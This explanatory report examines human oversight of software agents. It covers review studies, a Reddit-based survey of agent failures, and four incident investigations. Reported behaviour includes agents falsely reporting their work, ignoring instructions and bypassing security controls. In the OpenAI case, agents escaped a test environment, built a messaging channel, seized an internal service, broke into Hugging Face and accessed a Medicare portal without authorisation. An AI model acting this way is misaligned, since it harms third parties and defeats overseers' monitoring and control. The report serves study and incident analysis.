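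Studies of open-source projects suggest that the change in review extends beyond this company. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects produced more code with fewer human review comments per line, and that the rate was far lower for accounts that run fleets of agents. Comments per line are a rough measure, because reviewers may discuss a change elsewhere and long generated files may need little discussion.

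### How users oversee agents

Users can approve an agent's actions one at a time or let it work and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code approved all its actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced some approval with active monitoring. These figures do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed.

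Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied what users report when agents fail. They used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, and it identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them. The most common failure, at 15.4%, was an agent that kept running without making progress. Agents ignored explicit instructions in 13.0% of cases, departed from the expected plan in 11.5%, and falsely reported what they had done in 10.3%. Users complained 276 times that an agent took a consequential action without asking, and 81 times that it asked unnecessarily. People post about memorable problems, so these counts do not show how often each failure happens.

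Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users to rate short scenarios based on the posts. Users tended to rate the more severe types of failure as less noticeable, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types. They rated bypassing security controls as the most severe, at 4.24 out of 5. Only five of the 17 people who rated it said they had experienced it, but some of the others may have experienced it without noticing. Unfamiliarity may also have contributed to the correlation, because people who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. The study did not test whether users could detect the failures.

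Users also didn't reliably remember failures. When the researchers asked for an example before showing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated that scenario had experienced it. A company that simply asks its staff what has gone wrong will therefore probably get an incomplete list.

### From approving actions to setting goals and permissions

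In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current ways of building and deploying agents actively weaken human oversight. The drop in human review at He and colleagues' company fits this claim but does not establish it for agents in general. Position papers are more useful here for their proposals, though few of these have been tested.

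Many of these proposals would have people judge fewer but more important things. Gholinejad wants people to approve a project's main decisions and contracts (the commitments between its parts), and mechanical checks to compare every change with them. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, proposes giving agents contracts and explicit resource budgets, and treating oversight as a question of where to direct people's limited attention. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose "judgment written in advance", in which legal instruments set out an agent's authority and software evaluates them each time the agent acts.

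Standing permissions could solve the queue problem. If they covered 90% of the twenty agents' requests, only 12 an hour would remain, and the reviewer could spend five minutes on each. Software can also check permissions automatically, so they can stop an action even when a person wouldn't have time to review it.

The main objection is that people who approve a goal may never see the step that matters most. Suppose a company tells an agent to remove duplicate customer records and allows it to merge them. The agent treats a father and son with the same name and address as one customer, deletes the son's payment history, and reports that it has merged 312 duplicates. The goal was reasonable and the agent stayed within its permissions, but nobody reviewed its choice of what counted as a duplicate, which caused the harm. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that short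 summaries can hide decisive actions in this way. They add that the system that acted may also write the explanation and run the check that people use to judge it. A second system could argue against the first, as in the debate proposals, but it would need access to the original records.

Shi and DiFranzo would place checkpoints before actions that are consequential, uncertain or hard to reverse, rather than return to constant approval, because people get tired and start to approve by habit. Tomašev and colleagues similarly recommend stricter controls for irreversible tasks, such as sending an email or deleting a database, than for drafting an email. In the example, the agent could prepare the list of merges and wait for approval before deleting anything. This works only if someone has recognised in advance that merging is irreversible, and if the reviewer examines enough of the 312 merges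 to find the mistake.

Reviewers also need evidence and a way to repair mistakes. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Records of what agents did were clearly visible in 37, but only six clearly described where checkpoints came, four described independent validation, and two explained how to recover from a wrong action. Companies may have unpublished controls, so these counts do not show how many systems lack them. In *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues found a similar gap in 24 systems that carry out scientific research. Developers released the code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records that a reviewer needs to reproduce a result.

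Written goals and contracts can also become outdated. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular public repositories on GitHub and found instruction files for AI agents in about 49%. Among the files that named locations in the code, the median file had between 9.5% and 22% of those locations missing, depending on the counting method. This suggests that people do not always update these files when the code changes, although a missing location does not prove that an instruction is wrong. If agents check every action against an outdated contract, they may repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

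Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people responsible for agents still understand what the agents produce. An independent auditor would select a piece of work and ask its human contributors to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, they would have to pause development that depends on it until they could. Auditing only a sample keeps the burden small. If a team did not understand 10% of its work, 20 random audits would have an 88% chance of including at least one piece the team could not explain, and would detect it if the auditor recognised every failure. A single badly understood change would probably be missed, and it might cause damage before an audit took place.

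## Accident and incident investigations

A faulty software installation that nobody had checked cost the US trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Official or first-hand reports describe this failure and three others in detail: Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft in 2003, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and OpenAI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. The reports help show what people had checked beforehand, what they believed the systems could do, and how long they had to act.

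### Knight Capital's missed server

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would not have stopped sending orders if activated. In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg that reused the setting that had once switched the old function on. A technician failed to install the new code on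 one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

On 1 August, events unfolded as follows:

1. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
2. At 9:30, the market opened. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth sent out small orders without end.
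3. Staff looked for the cause while the system went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.
4. After about 45 minutes, Knight stopped the orders. By then, 212 customer orders had led to four million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight therefore had 89 minutes of warning before the market opened, but very little time afterwards. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions grew evenly, they passed the limit in less than a second. An automatic stop could have acted at that point, but Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not show the limits and that fell behind when trading was heavy. However, normal trading might sometimes have triggered a strict stop,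 because the account also held positions from other sources.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the loss. Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's procedures but did not check broadly whether its other systems could send wrong orders. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under its 2010 market access rule (SEC, 2013).

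### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is a US air and missile defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped every one, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence department. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, one American and one British (Fox News, *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*), killing three crew members. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it.

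Patriot had classified one of the two aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radar. Its operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, when people don't have time to examine every target. But in 30 days of fighting, the coalition flew 41,000 sorties, about 4,600 for each enemy missile that Patriot engaged.

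With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very reliable classifier will make some fatal mistakes. The Defense Science Board estimates that some 60 Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two mistaken attacks. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, which was one for every 20,500 sorties but 18% of its 11 engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory describes the 18% rate as unacceptable, and it led a general to request a separate study of the people involved.

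The missiles worked well, but the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly. It had already done so in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Batteries also received little information from other radars, so their operators had few ways to check the software's output.

The Board's public summary gives no times for the individual decisions, and the full report is classified. The Board also warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. It recommended repairing the identification system, setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control. More operator control would probably save friendly aircraft, but it could also make a battery too slow in a heavy missile attack.

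### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the car's software. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video.

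| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 s | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | The software classifies her as a bicycle, then predicts that she will stay in the next lane |
| 1.5 s | It classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her |
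| 1.2 s | It predicts a collision and begins a one-second delay |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | The delay ends, and the software sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer, at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for jaywalkers. Uber's managers very likely knew that jaywalking was common enough to matter, because the company trained operators to watch for it, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests.

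The software would have had enough time to stop the car if it had predicted her path correctly. The car was moving at about 20 m/s, and the software limited how hard it could brake (7 m/s²) and how quickly the braking could build up (5 m/s³). Within these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so the software had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, which was 3.5 seconds after the radar first detected her. By the time the software predicted a collision, it was too late to stop within the limits, and it was not programmed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

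Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software did not alert the operator, although the design relied on her to act. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency brake, because the two companies thought its radar and brake commands could conflict with Uber's. In Volvo's later simulations, this brake avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the brake might have performed worse in the actual crash.

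Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and none of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents across its test programme involved a car hitting a pedestrian. By the 3/p rule, however, 50,000 trips without a death rule out only a rate above about one death in 17,000 trips. The cars also had operators on board, so the test record measured people and software together.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and lack of measures against complacency. Experiments on automation bias give reason to expect such complacency. Uber had switched from two people in each car to one the previous autumn and rarely checked the videos of its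 operators. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber later put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's automatic braking switched on, removed the delay and changed the software to allow for jaywalkers. It also lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

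### OpenAI's agents and the alerts before the attack

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated computing environment to contain them. The models were supposed to solve the test problems but looked for the answers elsewhere, including on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that shows how many chances its staff had to intervene.

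| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff trace it to a test but advise that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests with additional protections |
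| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were probably responsible |

The attack began two weeks after the June alert, so OpenAI had far more time to act than the operator in Tempe. OpenAI's tools had detected unusual activity, but staff misjudged how serious it was. Incident response leaders did not realise that the agents had built a way to exchange messages, or understand why this mattered. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

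Another OpenAI agent had caused an incident that remained unknown for longer. While researching public spending on medicines, it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the agent copied unpublished statistics and internal files, though the government believes it did not access personal data.

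The access took place on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' activity during training. It waited another 30 days before e-mailing the government on 10 September. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, reports that the message went to a mailbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, but they did not discuss the access. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that e-mails and text messages show delays in Canberra too.

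OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' actions and written reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and pages them at any hour for the most serious alerts. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They let the 27 June test run because they saw no need to stop it, but the new rule requires a good reason to continue. OpenAI is also building tools to shut down tests across the company, and a protocol setting out who can order a shutdown.

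Some early evidence suggests that detection has improved. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that real-time monitoring had allowed the company to report another unauthorised access to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. This is one case, and the account comes from the company.

In November, the Australian government accepted the recommendations of an urgent review and called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It plans to make AI companies report such incidents immediately, but its statement contains no deadlines or penalties and does not define when a model counts as out of control, according to Infobae. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that a new regulator will evaluate models independently and be able to impose penalties. Until the law changes, companies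 decide whether to disclose these incidents.

### Where each failure lay

| Case | Specification | Operating conditions | Delay | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Largely automatic procedure for heavy missile attacks | Thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile | Not public | Left a known identification fault unrepaired |
| Knight Capital | No check that orders sent matched orders received | Ordinary trading, but with obsolete code on one server | 89 minutes of unread warnings, then 45 minutes of trading | No second check and no plan for incidents |
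| Uber | No provision for jaywalkers, and a one-second delay | Jaywalkers were common | Software predicted the collision 1.2 seconds before impact | One poorly supervised operator, and Volvo's brake disabled |
| OpenAI | Tests rewarded answers that agents had not worked out themselves | Agents more capable and cooperative than the environment allowed for | Two weeks from the June alert to the attack, and 84 days from the Medicare access to the e-mail | Staff did not recognise early signs or report quickly |

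Faster computation would have helped little at Knight or OpenAI, where people received warnings but did not read them or did not understand them. Uber's software needed to predict better in the few seconds it had. Patriot's problem was partly that its designers had balanced speed against care for a different kind of war.

### Complexity or ordinary mistakes

Knight's loss was largely due to ordinary mistakes in installation and management, rather than complexity or autonomy. SMARS used no learning and did one narrow job, and a second technician could have prevented the whole loss. Speed still determined the size of the loss, because SMARS made about 1,500 trades a second, far more than any person could make by mistake. The SEC observed that speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

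The objection is also strong for Uber, since an attentive operator or the Volvo's own braking system, if active, would probably have saved the woman's life or reduced her injuries. But Uber needed these precautions because its software could not reliably interpret the street. Her death required both this technical weakness and the managers' failure to protect people from it.

A working identification system would have lowered the risk for Patriot, but no such system is perfect, and over millions of observations even a well-run force would face some chance of a fatal error. Stopping OpenAI's test on 27 June might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but not the Medicare access, which had happened nine days earlier during a research task that gave staff much less reason to expect an attack.

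Basic precautions were therefore the easiest remedy in all four cases, and anyone who runs such a system should start with them. But their absence explains the Knight loss much better than it explains the actions of OpenAI's agents. Complexity and speed also made the precautions more important, because the systems failed in ways their owners had not foreseen or did damage before people could step in.

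### Selection, missing denominators and hindsight

These four cases cannot show how common such failures are. Investigators examine systems that have caused serious harm, and seldom those that worked or narrowly avoided an accident. Some failures also go undiscovered. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI found the Medicare access only by searching old records. According to Infobae, Anthropic told the Australian parliament that it had checked hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar access to Australian sites. This is useful evidence about how rare such cases are, but Anthropic did the search itself.

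The reports also cannot show how much a particular management fault raised the risk, because none of them compares the organisation with similar ones that had no accident. Suppose half of all trading firms in 2012 installed code without a second check. The missing check would still explain how Knight's error got through, but it would be a poor predictor of which firm would fail next.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Knight's staff were used to ignoring messages like the 97 e-mails, which seem impossible to ignore now. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals stand out only with hindsight. It also claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a weak test of the monitoring, because OpenAI improved it after learning what the agents had done. A monitor that flagged every run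 would also have paged the team in time, but its false alarms would overwhelm the staff. Ruling out 48 false alarms a day, at half an hour each, would take 24 hours of staff time.

Early accounts can also be wrong. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later issued corrections about how long the attack had lasted, which datasets it had affected and what part third parties had played.

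An investigation's independence also matters. The NTSB had no stake in Uber's test programme, while OpenAI wrote the main account of its own response. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also studied the agents' behaviour, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the decision on 27 June to let the test continue and the discovery of the agents' role on 20 July.
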